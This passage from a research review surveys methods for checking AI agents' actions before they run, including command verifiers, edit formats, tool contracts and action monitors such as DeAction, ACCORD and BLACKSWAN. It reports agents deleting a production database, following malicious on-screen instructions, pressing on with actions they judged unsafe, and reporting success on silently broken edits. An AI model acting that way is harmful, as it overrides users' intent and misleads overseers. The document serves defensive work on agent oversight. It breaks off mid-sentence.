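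Althoubi tested this on 9,930 commands for 482 programs, all known in advance to be valid or invalid. The 1,986 valid commands came from a collection of examples that volunteers maintain. Altering commands produced four groups of 1,986 invalid ones, each with a different error: broken syntax, a program that doesn't exist, an invalid long option (like `--count`) or an invalid short option (like `-c`).

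The verifier caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands and rejected 10.0 percent of the valid ones. All 198 false alarms came from the option check, which rejected real options that were missing from the extracted list. For example, `grep` also accepts the British spelling `--colour`, which a list built from help text can easily miss. The syntax and program checks raised no false alarms and together caught half of the errors.

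That last result follows from how the test was designed. The two checks caught half of the errors because two of the four equal groups contained only the errors they look for. They raised no false alarms because a command counts as malformed if the shell's parser rejects it, and the verifier uses the same parser. Sharing the parser is an advantage in practice, since the parser can't be wrong about what it accepts. But the result doesn't show how often agents make these mistakes. Althoubi also tried 42 commands written by a Claude model, and all were valid.

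Most commands with these errors would have failed without changing anything, even with no verifier. A check helps more when one line contains several commands. The line `rm prices.csv; mvv new.csv prices.csv` deletes the old price list and then fails on the misspelled `mvv`. A verifier that reads the whole line first can reject it before the old list is deleted.

Althoubi recommends blocking a command that fails the syntax or program check, but only warning about a doubtful option. Ignoring options written as a single dash followed by several letters, which are especially ambiguous, reduced false alarms to 7.0 percent. The catch rate stayed the same, but none of the planted errors took that form, so the test could not have shown a drop. The checks typically take less than three milliseconds, so it is practical to run them on every command.

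### An edit that lands one line off

Althoubi's second experiment concerns file edits, where silent failures are much more common. Suppose a car rental company's program contains these lines, and an agent has to raise the daily price from 40 to 45:

```
1  log("new booking")
2  total = 40 * days
3  send_invoice(total)
```

The agent reads the file and decides to replace line 2 with `total = 45 * days`. Before the edit arrives, a colleague adds a comment at the top, which pushes everything down by one line. The edit then produces this:

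```
1  # Weekday prices
2  total = 45 * days
3  total = 40 * days
4  send_invoice(total)
```

Customers still pay 40 because line 3 overwrites the new price, and the line that logged each booking is gone. The program still runs without raising an error, so the agent reports success.

The agent could instead have asked to replace the text `total = 40 * days`, which works even if the line has moved. If the colleague had changed the price to 42 in the meantime, the search would find nothing and return an error, and the agent could then reread the file.

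To measure the difference, Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files and wrote out the correct final version of each file beforehand. Althoubi then expressed the edits in several formats and, before applying the edits, changed the files slightly by shifting lines or altering the indentation. The remaining cases in each row of the table were clean failures.

| How the edit identifies its place | Correct after the file changed | Silently wrong |
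|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Quoted text, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring spaces | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted text, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Diff with surrounding lines | 38–54% | 0% |

Exact matching is safe but often fails, since even a change in indentation prevents a match. Approximate matching seems the best compromise for single-part edits, but when an edit has several parts, each part quotes less text and silent failures rise from 2.3 to 39 percent. Naming the function to replace is risky even in an unchanged file, because two functions can have the same name. Those edits change the wrong function 12.7 percent of the time.

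The zeros in the table also depend on what the software does when the quoted text occurs twice. If it refuses to apply the edit, nothing changes in the wrong place. When Althoubi let it use the first match, about 2 percent of the edits silently changed the wrong place. A stricter tool, which requires a minimum amount of quoted text and accepts an approximate match only if it is clearly better than the second-best match, made one silent error in 8,320 trials. It applied about half of the single-part edits to changed files, while approximate matching applied 98 percent.

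The form of an action largely decides whether a program can catch a mistake in it. If an edit quotes the text the agent expects to find, a program can reject it when the text doesn't match, but an edit that gives only a line number will be accepted in any file that is long enough. A click at a pixel position has the same weakness as a line number, which is why the agents that selected buttons by identity coped with shifting pages. The command that deleted PocketOS's database gave only the volume's ID. If it had also had to name the environment, and the agent had written "staging", Railway's system could have detected the mismatch and refused the command.

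These checks show only that the computer can carry out an action as written. Althoubi says they don't test whether the action is the right one. For example, the command that deleted the PocketOS volume was valid and had a valid ID.

### Conditions before and after a tool runs

Rules can take in more than the form of an action. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give each of an agent's tools a contract with a precondition, which must hold before the tool runs, and a postcondition. The notation is

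{*P*} *t* {*Q*}

where *t* is the tool, *P* its precondition and *Q* its postcondition. The software keeps a record of facts it has accepted so far, and the agent can call the tool only if that record satisfies *P*. Once the tool has run, its result enters the record only if it satisfies *Q*. Otherwise the software discards the result and leaves the record as it was.

A contract for a refund tool might require that an earlier lookup supplied the order number, that the order belongs to this customer, and that the refund is no larger than the payment. This would stop an agent from issuing a refund for an order number it made up. The postcondition might require a confirmation for the same amount, but the software can check that only after the money has been sent.

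On three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real tools, GPT-5.2 with ToolGate completed an average of 57.0 percent of the tasks. The average fell to 52.5 percent without preconditions, 46.2 percent without postconditions, and 37.6 percent without either. The postconditions contributed more, but ToolGate checks them after the tool has run. They stop a bad result from misleading the agent's next step and cannot prevent the tool from sending an email, which limits what the results show about write actions.

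ToolGate rejected 17.6 percent of the calls on this benchmark before they ran, most often because they contained invented values. It rejected another 11.8 percent after they ran, most often because the results were empty. Both figures are shares of all calls, so they don't measure what fraction of the wrong calls ToolGate caught.

A program can enforce a rule about permitted effects before an action is committed if the effects are visible by then. For example, it can check a Terraform plan against the rule "destroy nothing", or count the rows deleted inside an open transaction. Without a preview, it can check only the inputs and the facts on record, which may be wrong. If the account still lists the old office address, a delivery there would satisfy a rule that deliveries must go to the saved address.

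### A second model that reads the task

Covering every possible mistake with fixed rules would require a very long list. The alternative is to give a second model the task and the proposed action, and ask whether the action fits the task. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes DeAction, a system that does this for computer-use agents. An action passes if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and plausibly helps to complete the task. A clumsy or unsuccessful action can still pass if it is a genuine attempt.

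DeAction checks each action in two stages to save time. First, a model quickly judges whether the action is an obvious step, such as opening the mail program when the task is to send an email. If so, the action runs. Otherwise, a model examines the screenshot for planted instructions, works out what the click or keystroke does, predicts the result and compares it with the task. If it rejects the action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can propose another.

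The model also needs to know what has happened so far. Ning and colleagues found that giving it a sentence or so about each earlier step worked better than giving it the screenshots, and reduced the time per step from 18 to 11 seconds.

The researchers tested DeAction on 2,264 actions from 558 runs. Three annotators had labelled the actions, exactly 1,000 of them as off-task. Over half of the off-task actions followed malicious instructions on the screen, but 210 were harmful mistakes with no attacker involved and 228 were merely irrelevant. Harmful mistakes are rare in ordinary runs, so the researchers had a model invent plausible ones and inserted them into recordings of real runs. In one example, an agent extracts the subtitles from a video as asked and then deletes the video, as if tidying up.

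With GPT-5.1 Thinking as the judge, DeAction caught 76.8 percent of the off-task actions. Its published precision implies that it also rejected about 7 percent of the on-task ones. Two earlier methods, Task Shield and InferAct, caught slightly fewer off-task actions with the same model and rejected roughly 37 and 44 percent of the on-task actions, respectively. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, InferAct caught 96 percent of the off-task actions but rejected about 80 percent of the on-task ones.

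DeAction caught 90 percent of the actions that followed malicious instructions, but only 74 percent of the agent's own harmful mistakes and 68 percent of its irrelevant actions. (These figures imply an overall catch rate of about 81 percent, so they probably come from a different configuration.) A planted instruction is visible on the screen, but a mistake such as deleting a file after finishing with it can look like reasonable cleanup.

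Off-task actions were also far more common in the test than they would be in normal use. Suppose that 20 of an agent's next 1,000 actions are off-task. At the rates measured with GPT-5.1 Thinking, DeAction would stop about 15 of them and let five through. It would also flag 67 good actions, so more than four in five of its flags would be mistaken.

Ning and colleagues also ran DeAction live on OSWorld, using the faster GPT-5.1 Instant. It objected to about 16 percent of the steps, although nobody was attacking the agents. Many of those objections must have been false alarms, because harmful mistakes are rare in ordinary runs. Even so, the success rate fell only for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 42.9 to 40.7 percent. It rose from 26.0 to 30.7 percent for OpenAI's agent and from 39.0 to 39.6 percent for the open model OpenCUA-72B. After most objections the agent proposed another action that passed,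 so a false alarm usually led only to a retry. The checks took 7.2 seconds of an average step of 28.1 seconds.

### What is under the click

A computer-use agent usually proposes a click by describing what it means to do, such as opening the folder "SpecialProjects", and giving the coordinates of a pixel. Even when the description is right, the coordinates may point to a neighboring folder. Ning and colleagues found that DeAction's errors in judging actions included misreading coordinates.

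Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* that earlier critics (models that assess an agent's steps) miss such errors because they rely on the agent's words. Their critic, HiViG, draws a red X on the screenshot exactly where the agent proposes to click. It identifies what is under the X, predicts how the screen will change, and judges whether that helps with the task. If it rates the action "Bad", it explains why and the agent tries again.

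HiViG is a fairly small critic model, with 8 billion parameters. To train it, Lee and colleagues took correct actions from recorded runs and had another model introduce typical errors into some of them, such as clicking just beside a button or typing before selecting the text field. In 30 percent of the examples they hid the agent's stated intention, so that HiViG had to look at the picture. An agent guided by HiViG succeeded on 51.5 percent of phone tasks. This fell to 47.1 percent when no intentions were hidden in training, and to 46.4 percent without the X.

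Across web, phone and Windows tasks, HiViG raised the average success rate of Gemini-3-Flash from 41.4 to 50.4 percent. HiViG checks the agent's proposed actions and also gives it a running summary of what it has achieved. On the web tasks, Gemini-3-Flash completed 30.0 percent with neither feature, 35.1 percent with the check, 42.9 percent with the summary and 45.5 percent with both, so most of the improvement on those tasks came from the summary. The other agent tested, Qwen3-VL-32B, took an average of 17.4 seconds per step with HiViG and 8.2 seconds without it.

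*OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately critic models judge individual actions, which success rates don't show. The researchers had a small model propose 738 actions on phones, websites and desktops, and human experts marked each one as right or wrong. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 68.2 percent of the actions, and the researchers' own critic, OS-Oracle-7B, on 68.0 percent. Random guessing would give 50 percent. Current models may well do better.

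Judging whether an action is correct is harder than what DeAction does, because a wrong click can still be a genuine attempt at the right task. If an agent that should order A4 paper opens the page for A3, DeAction might reasonably allow the click as exploration, but a critic that judges correctness should flag it.

A weak critic can make an agent perform worse than it would with no critic. When GPT-4o reviewed the actions of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small computer-use agent, it tended to lower the agent's success rate because it rejected good actions and misdirected the agent. The critic OS-Oracle-7B raised the same agent's success rate on OSWorld, but only from 29.2 to 31.0 percent. Lee and colleagues found that GUI-Critic-R1, a critic trained on phone apps, improved Qwen3-VL-32B's results on phone tasks by about five percentage points but reduced Gemini-3-Flash's success rate on web tasks from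 30.5 to 22.1 percent.

### Why the agent shouldn't be its own verifier

A second model adds delay and expense. It would be simpler to tell the agent, which has already seen the task and the screen, to think before it acts. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested how well this works with BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 computer tasks on which a sensible person would stop, ask or do something different. They call an agent's failure to do so blind goal-directedness and divide it into three patterns, with 30 tasks for each.

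In the first pattern, the context makes a harmless instruction harmful. For example, a user asks the agent to share agenda notes with colleagues, but the file also contains private notes. In the second, the instruction leaves something out and the agent guesses. A user asks the agent to run the script in a folder that tidies up files, but the folder contains two scripts, and one deletes everything. In the third, the goal is contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone permission to read and change them.

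A model judged whether the agent in each run intended to continue regardless and whether it took the undesirable action. In a sample of 48 runs, its verdicts matched people's about 94 percent of the time. On average, the nine models tested intended to continue in 80.8 percent of the tasks and took the undesirable action in 41.3 percent. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Intended to press on | Carried it through |
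|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |

Llama's low figure in the last column reflects a lack of ability more than caution, since it usually planned to go ahead and then failed. Impossible tasks, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk, also lower every model's completion rate.

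These rates show that an agent can't be relied on to stop by itself when it should. They don't predict how often an agent will do something foolish in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined their tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably provoked the behaviour.

The researchers then added one of two instructions to the prompt. One told the agent not to pursue the goal blindly and to consider safety, privacy and feasibility. The other also told it to pause and reflect before each step. With the reflective version, Claude Opus 4's rate of intending to press on fell from 63.3 to 21.1 percent, and GPT-4.1's fell from 84.4 to 44.4 percent. These were the largest improvements. Such instructions are worth adding because they take only a few sentences, but Claude Opus 4 still intended to press on in about one task in five, which is a lot when the action is irreversible.

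In some of the remaining failures, the agent recognized that an action was unsafe but took it anyway. Asked to open up the confidential files, o4-mini wrote that the setting was insecure and recommended a safer one, then typed the insecure command. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the huge partition was unsafe and unrealistic, but went ahead because the user had requested it. Nothing forced either agent to act on its own verdict. Software that asks a separate model to check the action, and holds the action until it gets an answer, would at least make the action depend on the verdict. BLIND-ACT doesn't test such an arrangement, though Shayegani and colleagues suggest monitors of this kind as future work.

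Somewhat newer models still have the problem. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 300 tasks with harmless instructions. Some tasks involve traps such as phishing sites, but in 141 of the 300 the harm would come from the agent's own actions, such as sending an outsider a document that contains passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in at least one of three attempts on 62.4 percent of those 141 tasks, and Claude 4.5 Opus did so on 40.4 percent. Counting the worst of three attempts raises the figures, and the tasks differ from BLIND-ACT's, so the two sets of results don't show whether models have improved. Ding and colleagues also observed that the models' caution mostly appeared in the first few steps and rarely returned later in the run.

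Ding and colleagues found that the harmful share rose from 62.4 to 87.9 percent when one copy of Claude 4.5 Sonnet split each task into parts and another copy carried them out. They attribute the rise to the splitting, since each part looks innocent without the rest of the task. A second model that checks an agent's actions has the same problem if it receives only the next step, so it also needs the user's original instruction and a history of the run.

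Even then, the second model can judge only what it is given. In the BLIND-ACT task with the two scripts, a second model given the agent's screenshot gets the same two file names as the agent. It may be more likely to flag them, but it can't tell which script deletes the files unless something reads the scripts' code.

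## Looking for evidence that an action is wrong before it runs

An agent can read a script's code to find out whether it deletes files, without running it. The agent at PocketOS could likewise have read Railway's documentation before it deleted the volume.

A verifier can build on this by holding back a write action while an agent looks up the facts the action depends on. This is probably the closest thing to a test that a live application allows. Unlike in a coding agent's tests, the action doesn't run during the check, so nobody needs to copy or reset the application, but the verifier has to work out the result from the application's current state. The check can address whether the intended change is the right one, which Althoubi's fixed rules don't address. Its evidence comes from the application itself rather than from a model's prediction of the next screen.

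### Three extra items in the cart

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The shopping cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing, which the instruction doesn't mention. An agent that goes straight to placing the order buys those too, though it could have found them by checking the cart first.

To find out how often agents fail this way, the researchers examined failed runs by GPT-5-mini working without a verifier. Thirty were on AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications, and 30 were on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In 11 of the AppWorld failures, the agent had never looked up something it needed. In ten, it had the information in its history but acted against it. The other nine had different causes, such as faulty logic. Of the ALFWorld failures, eight involved information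 the agent never looked up, 20 involved acting against information it had, and two had other causes.

These counts are rough. A language model labelled the AppWorld runs, and a script labelled the ALFWorld ones. The script recorded an oversight whenever the agent had seen enough of the objects it needed but failed to pick them up, treat them or put them in place. Some of those 20 failures may have had other causes.

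Agents often skipped a lookup because they judged it unnecessary. One agent that had to delete a payment card from the user's applications deleted it from one and assumed that no other stored it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents overlook information they already have when it appeared many steps earlier or in a long response with many irrelevant fields.

### How ACCORD checks a write action

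ACCORD first identifies which actions are write actions. In AppWorld, it relies on each function's web request type, since GET normally reads data and POST, PUT and DELETE change it. If an application has no such labels, a language model classifies each function once from its description. Declaring the task complete also counts as a write action.

When the main agent proposes a write action, the software pauses the action and sends the proposal to a second agent, along with the user's instruction and the history of the run. The second agent searches the history for facts relevant to the action. It looks up any missing facts with read-only calls, and the software blocks any attempt to write. The second agent then compares what it found with each requirement in the instruction and checks unclear references, such as which of two people called John the user means.

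The second agent then approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the software removes the rejected attempt from the main agent's history and adds the evidence that the second agent found. This evidence is supposed to contain only facts, not opinions, so that the main agent corrects its action based on the state of the application. In the shopping example, the second agent would open the cart, compare it with the checklist and report the three extra items. The main agent would then propose an order without them.

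ACCORD has two rules that favour letting actions through. The second agent is instructed to approve an action if it can't determine whether the action is correct. ACCORD also limits the number of rejections, and once a run reaches the limit, further write actions go ahead even if the second agent objects.

ACCORD also adds a few sentences to the main agent's instructions, telling it to survey the available functions before starting and to read content instead of guessing what it contains.

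### Looking things up compared with thinking again

The table shows the percentage of AppWorld tasks that agents completed, meaning they passed all the benchmark's tests. The 417 challenge tasks need longer sequences of actions and more coordination between applications than the 168 normal ones.

| Model | Normal tasks, no verifier | Normal tasks, ACCORD | Challenge tasks, no verifier | Challenge tasks, ACCORD |
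|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7% | 78.0% | 42.0% | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% | 92.3% | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% | 81.5% | 63.1% | 69.8% |

Jiang and colleagues also tried self-critique, in which GPT-5-mini reviewed and revised each write action before running it. This slightly lowered its success rate, to 60.1 percent on the normal tasks and 40.1 percent on the challenge tasks. On ALFWorld the rate fell from 70.6 to 62.4 percent, while ACCORD raised it to 78.0 percent. The model often rejected actions because of mistaken assumptions about the application, and more reasoning can't reveal facts the agent hasn't checked, such as the contents of a cart.

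However, most of ACCORD's gain on the challenge tasks came from the added instructions. With the instructions alone, GPT-5-mini completed 60.4 percent of those tasks, and the second agent added only 2.2 points. On the normal tasks, the instructions added 8.3 points and the second agent another 6.0. Telling an agent to look before it acts is therefore an easy first step. These scores don't measure how many harmful actions the second agent stopped, which matters more when an action can't be undone.

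An agent that can afford only a few lookups has to choose among them. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, give each of the agent's beliefs a priority:

priority = importance to the task + relevance to the next action + time since last checked + uncertainty

The agent looks up its highest-priority belief if that priority is above a threshold and lookups remain. The uncertainty term relies on the agent's confidence, so it contributes little when the agent is confidently wrong. Song and Cai found that lookups made agents' beliefs more accurate, but they tested this only in small artificial worlds, where each lookup returned the true value.

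### Why a wrong action can pass every check

Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* that a verifier should look for evidence against an action instead of evidence for it. In their example, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the attendees. The agent confirms the amount on the bill and finds the guest list on the invitation, so the action seems well supported, but one guest had cancelled by message. They call their system BLACKSWAN, after the philosopher Karl Popper's example that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove.

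The difference matters in an AppWorld task where a user wants to turn off the alarms for meetings that coworkers have cancelled by email. Agents using ACCORD and BLACKSWAN both searched for "cancel meeting" and found two emails. Before ACCORD's agent finished, its verifier searched for "cancel", found the same two meetings and approved. BLACKSWAN raised the possibility that somebody had cancelled without using the word "cancel". It searched for phrases such as "cannot make" and found a third email, titled "Skip this time?"

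A verifier can find the decisive fact and still approve a wrong answer. In another task, the user asked whether they had recently returned a crescent wrench. ACCORD's verifier found a returned "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench" but approved the answer "no" because the name didn't include the word "crescent". BLACKSWAN looked up the product and found that the shop listed its type as "crescent wrench". Oh and colleagues chose both cases to illustrate their argument, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

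Psychologists have studied the same tendency in people since 1960, when Peter Wason asked volunteers to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was any increasing sequence, but many people guessed something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two, and tested only sequences that fitted their guess. Language models often do this too. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tested 12 models on a version of the task that used categories of things instead of numbers. The models that mostly tested examples fitting their guess tended to do worst.

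Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Failing to Falsify* that prompting models to test opposites or to track two complementary rules can raise their success rate. The average rose from 42 to 56 percent for models that reasoned at length before answering. Models that answered directly benefited only from the advice to test opposites.

Bertolazzi and colleagues explain that looking for confirmation can still expose a mistake if the guess is too broad. The agent's guest list was too broad because it included someone who hadn't come, and checking each person on it for proof of attendance could have revealed that. The list of cancelled meetings was too narrow, so a verifier has to search outside it to find the missing third meeting, because rechecking the two correct entries won't reveal it.

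### The dinner bill, stage by stage

BLACKSWAN checks a write action in three stages, called expect, suspect and test. In the dinner example, suppose the bill was $120 and the invitation names the user and three friends, Ana, Ben and Chloe. The agent writes code to request $30 from each friend, and the software holds the code back.

In the expect stage, the model states what the action should achieve: Ana, Ben and Chloe will each receive a request for $30, their equal share of last night's dinner. The statement covers only this action, so unfinished parts of the task don't count as evidence against the action. The model writes the statement before looking anything up, so it can't adjust the statement to fit the evidence.

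In the suspect stage, the model writes down up to five specific ways the action could be wrong. The instructions include five kinds of error to consider: acting on the wrong thing, covering only part of a set, using a wrong value, missing something about the current state of the application, and leaving out something the task required. The model must link each suspicion to the task or to a part of the code, such as the list of recipients. To help with this, the software lists every input to every call, including optional ones the agent left at their defaults.

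In the test stage, the agent uses its existing history and new read-only lookups to reach a verdict on each suspicion.

| Suspicion | Part of the action | What the agent finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on the invitation did not come | Recipients | A message from Chloe cancelling | Confirmed |
| $120 is not the final total | Amount | A receipt for $120, including the tip | Dismissed |
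| The user has already requested the money | Existing requests | No earlier request for this dinner | Dismissed |
| The payment service will fail during the request | Payment call | Nothing that can settle the question | Deferred |

One confirmed suspicion is enough to withhold the action. The agent now knows that three people shared the meal, so it drafts requests for $40 from Ana and Ben. This is another write action, so it goes through the same stages.

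The model can't add, drop or reword suspicions once testing begins. Oh and colleagues compare this with preregistration in science, where researchers record their hypotheses before collecting data. A model that generates suspicions while it searches tends to produce ones that are likely to be easy to resolve. A fixed list can still omit the right suspicion. If it doesn't include the possibility that a guest has cancelled, for example, the model may not open the messages at all.

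### How well BLACKSWAN works

Oh and colleagues tested BLACKSWAN on the AppWorld challenge tasks with Qwen3.5-27B. ACCORD's code was not public, so they rebuilt it from its paper and had to guess some details, including how many worked examples to put in the agent's instructions. The table gives their results and the original figure.

| System | Worked examples | Completed, with extended reasoning | Completed, without |
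|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 1 | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACCORD, rebuilt | 1 | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| ACCORD, rebuilt | 3 | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| ACCORD, original report | Not stated | 69.8% | Not reported |
| BLACKSWAN | 1 | 84.7% | 81.5% |

With extended reasoning, BLACKSWAN clearly outperforms ACCORD, but the size of its lead depends a lot on the comparison. The lead is 21 points when both have one example, 15 points against the original figure, and 13 points when ACCORD has three examples.

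BLACKSWAN differs from ACCORD in several ways, so the researchers also varied two parts of its design separately. They changed whether the model looked for ways the action could be wrong or for conditions it needed to meet, and whether the model wrote these down before testing or formed them as it went along. These are the completion rates on the challenge tasks without extended reasoning:

| What the model looks for | Written down first | Formed during testing |
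|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Conditions the action must meet | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for errors added 5.6 points when the model wrote its list first and almost nothing when it didn't. This is better evidence for combining the two steps than for looking for errors alone. The gain is also not large compared with the variation in BLACKSWAN's score, which was about three points between runs. Even the weakest version scored far above the agent without a verifier, which scored 48.0 percent but may have had fewer worked examples. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from features all four versions share, such as looking things up before each write action.

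BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4 percent of the actions it checked, and the rebuilt ACCORD rejected 8.4 percent. Some of the rejected actions were presumably correct, so these rates don't measure how many wrong actions each system caught. BLACKSWAN also looked in more relevant places. The verifier's lookups never reached the application where the error was in 11.3 percent of BLACKSWAN's failed tasks, compared with 53.1 percent of ACCORD's.

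An unnecessary rejection usually just means writing another draft, but the extra drafts and lookups add up. At a common list price for Qwen3.5-27B, a challenge task cost about 5 cents with no verifier, 13 cents with ACCORD and 45 cents with BLACKSWAN. BLACKSWAN's added cost was roughly $1.50 for each additional task completed. It also made the model generate over six times as much text as with no verifier, so it is probably much slower. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 77.5 percent of the tasks unaided and only 83.5 percent with BLACKSWAN, at a cost of more than $5 for each additional task. That may be a sensible price for avoiding a wrong payment, but probably not for correcting a playlist.

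### Actions the agent never proposes

The most common error for every agent in these tests was omitting a required change. A verifier that runs only when an agent proposes a write action has nothing to check when the agent omits one. For example, if an agent needs to delete a payment card from two applications but proposes deleting it from only one, the proposed deletion is still correct.

Both ACCORD and BLACKSWAN deal with this by checking the agent's declaration that the task is complete. BLACKSWAN prepares for the check when the agent first lists an application's functions, by matching the words of the task to the functions that could carry them out. At the end, BLACKSWAN shows the model which matched write functions the agent never called and requires it to name any part of the task that isn't done.

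This helps, but many omissions remain. BLACKSWAN left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 challenge tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. BLACKSWAN rejected the final declaration in 20.7 percent of the tasks that ended in failure and 2.9 percent of those that succeeded. ACCORD rejected it in 1.8 percent of failures and 4.1 percent of successes, so its final check did not help distinguish the two. Tasks that BLACKSWAN rescued at the final check count as successes, so its figures understate how useful the check was.

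A check at the end can also be too late. For example, an agent might cancel an old flight when it should have booked the new one first. A verifier that runs after the cancellation can detect the missing booking and prompt the agent to make it, but the new flight may be full by then.

### Doubts that no lookup can settle

Some instructions remain ambiguous even after the agent has looked up everything it can. If a friend joined the group only for dessert, the messages may not show whether the user wants that friend to pay an equal share. BLACKSWAN instructs the model to defer a suspicion that rests only on a different reading of the task. A deferred suspicion doesn't stop an action, so the agent proceeds with its own interpretation. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the same ambiguity can recur across drafts, and they suggest treating a recurring suspicion as a sign that the agent should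 ask the user.

BLACKSWAN also defers questions that only execution can answer, and then runs the action. That is reasonable when the question is whether the network will fail, since a failure usually produces an error message and the agent can try again. It is much riskier when the question is whether saving a calendar entry will email 300 people.

BLACKSWAN doesn't always block an action after confirming a suspicion about it. The agent can redraft a blocked action up to three times, and the last draft runs whatever the verdict. In a benchmark, running a doubtful draft loses nothing because an agent that stops fails the task anyway. Anyone using this method on a live account would need to change that rule, along with ACCORD's limit on rejections.

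### From programming interfaces to screens

These results come from programming interfaces and text commands. BLACKSWAN also improved an agent's success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 38.1 to 50.8 percent. But the agent called functions such as `view_product` and `buy`, each labelled as reading or writing, rather than operating the shop through a screen.

Buttons on a screen aren't labelled as read or write actions, and one click can do both. Opening an email shows its contents but may also mark it as read and notify the sender. Clicking "Next" on a form may show the next page and save the current one. Software must recognise write actions before it can hold them back, and models have done this unreliably on live websites.

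Looking for evidence can also require the agent to act. In ALFWorld, an agent has to walk to a closed cupboard and open it to see inside. BLACKSWAN counts both steps as write actions, so its verifier can't take them. A computer-use agent has a similar problem if it is halfway through a payment form and needs to check the user's messages. Leaving the page may erase the form, so the agent needs a second window, which some applications don't allow.

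The closest evidence for screens comes from *Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a verifier that clicks through an application after an agent has finished. On OSWorld, the verifier's verdicts matched the benchmark's own checker 74 percent of the time without clicking and 82 percent of the time with it. The verifier is called VeriCUA, the same name as a different system by Sun and colleagues.

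This verifier needs to be told where to look. In one case, it had to check whether an agent had disabled the Presenter Console setting. It found the setting in two steps when the request named the menu containing it, but failed to find it in nine steps when the request named only the setting. A suspicion about a screen should therefore include what might be wrong and where the evidence would be.

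This verifier is instructed not to change anything, but nothing else prevents it from doing so, and Wang and colleagues note that its clicks do alter the application's state. They train it on finished runs in simulated machines, where a stray click does little harm. In a live shop, a stray click could place the order the verifier was supposed to check.

A safer approach is to get the evidence without using the screen. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a desktop agent whose verifier can run only a restricted set of read-only commands. Sun and colleagues also allow only approved commands, and they compare a fingerprint of the relevant data before and after each inspection to check that nothing changed. Both methods need access to the machine or its data, which a shop's customer doesn't have.

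The application is also more likely to change during a longer check. BLACKSWAN can make up to 50 lookups for a single action, and someone else in the household could add something to the cart meanwhile. The agent would therefore still need a quick recheck just before it clicks.

Some evidence may lie outside the application where the agent is about to act. In the printer paper example, the shop has no record that the office has moved. But if the agent can search the company's email through a programming interface, it can test the suspicion that the saved address is out of date without touching the order page. A message about the move would be enough to stop the order. If the search finds nothing, the address could still be wrong.

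## Deciding whether to run the action, refuse it or ask a person

When lookups leave some doubt about a delivery address, a person or a program has to decide what to do with the order. The verifier supplies a verdict or a score, but the right response also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A one percent chance of error is a good reason to delay deleting a database, but not to delay an order for two boxes of paper.

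### When a check pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, and *L* the unrecoverable loss if a wrong action goes ahead. The verifier has a catch rate *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*. Each false alarm causes a loss of *c*, and each check causes a loss of *k*.

Without a check, the expected loss per action is *pL*. With a check, the wrong actions that get past the verifier still cost *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, false alarms cost (1 − *p*)*fc*, and the check itself costs *k*. The check is worth making if it lowers the total, which simplifies to

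*p* · *s* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *c* + *k*

The left side is the loss the check prevents on average, and the right side is its price.

Suppose 1 percent of actions are wrong, and the verifier catches 76 percent of them but also stops 5 percent of the correct ones. Running the verifier costs $0.10 per action, and each false alarm costs $2 of a person's time, so checking costs about $0.20 per action in total. If a wrong action loses $10,000, the check prevents an expected loss of $76 per action. If a wrong action loses $1, the check prevents less than one cent and isn't worth running. The check breaks even when a wrong action loses about $26.

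In 10,000 such actions, the verifier stops 76 of the 100 wrong ones, lets 24 through and raises 495 false alarms. At $10,000 per mistake, it prevents losses of $760,000 for about $2,000. But the 24 missed errors cost $240,000, or roughly $25 for every action that goes ahead. A check can therefore be well worth its cost and still leave an action too risky to run. If the action is worth only $10 to the user, the agent shouldn't take it even if it passes the check.

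The calculation uses one catch rate for all mistakes. A verifier that catches misspelled names but misses wrong recipients may have a catch rate of 76 percent overall and a much lower one for the mistakes that account for most of *L*. The calculation should use the catch rate for those mistakes, but developers seldom publish that rate.

### Acting or asking

An agent usually has more options than running an action or dropping it. *CASEL* (2026) describes a controller that estimates the chance of failure, multiplies it by the consequence, and chooses among six responses: run the action, verify it further, try it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify, ask for approval, or abstain.

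For the choice between acting and asking, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple threshold. An agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least

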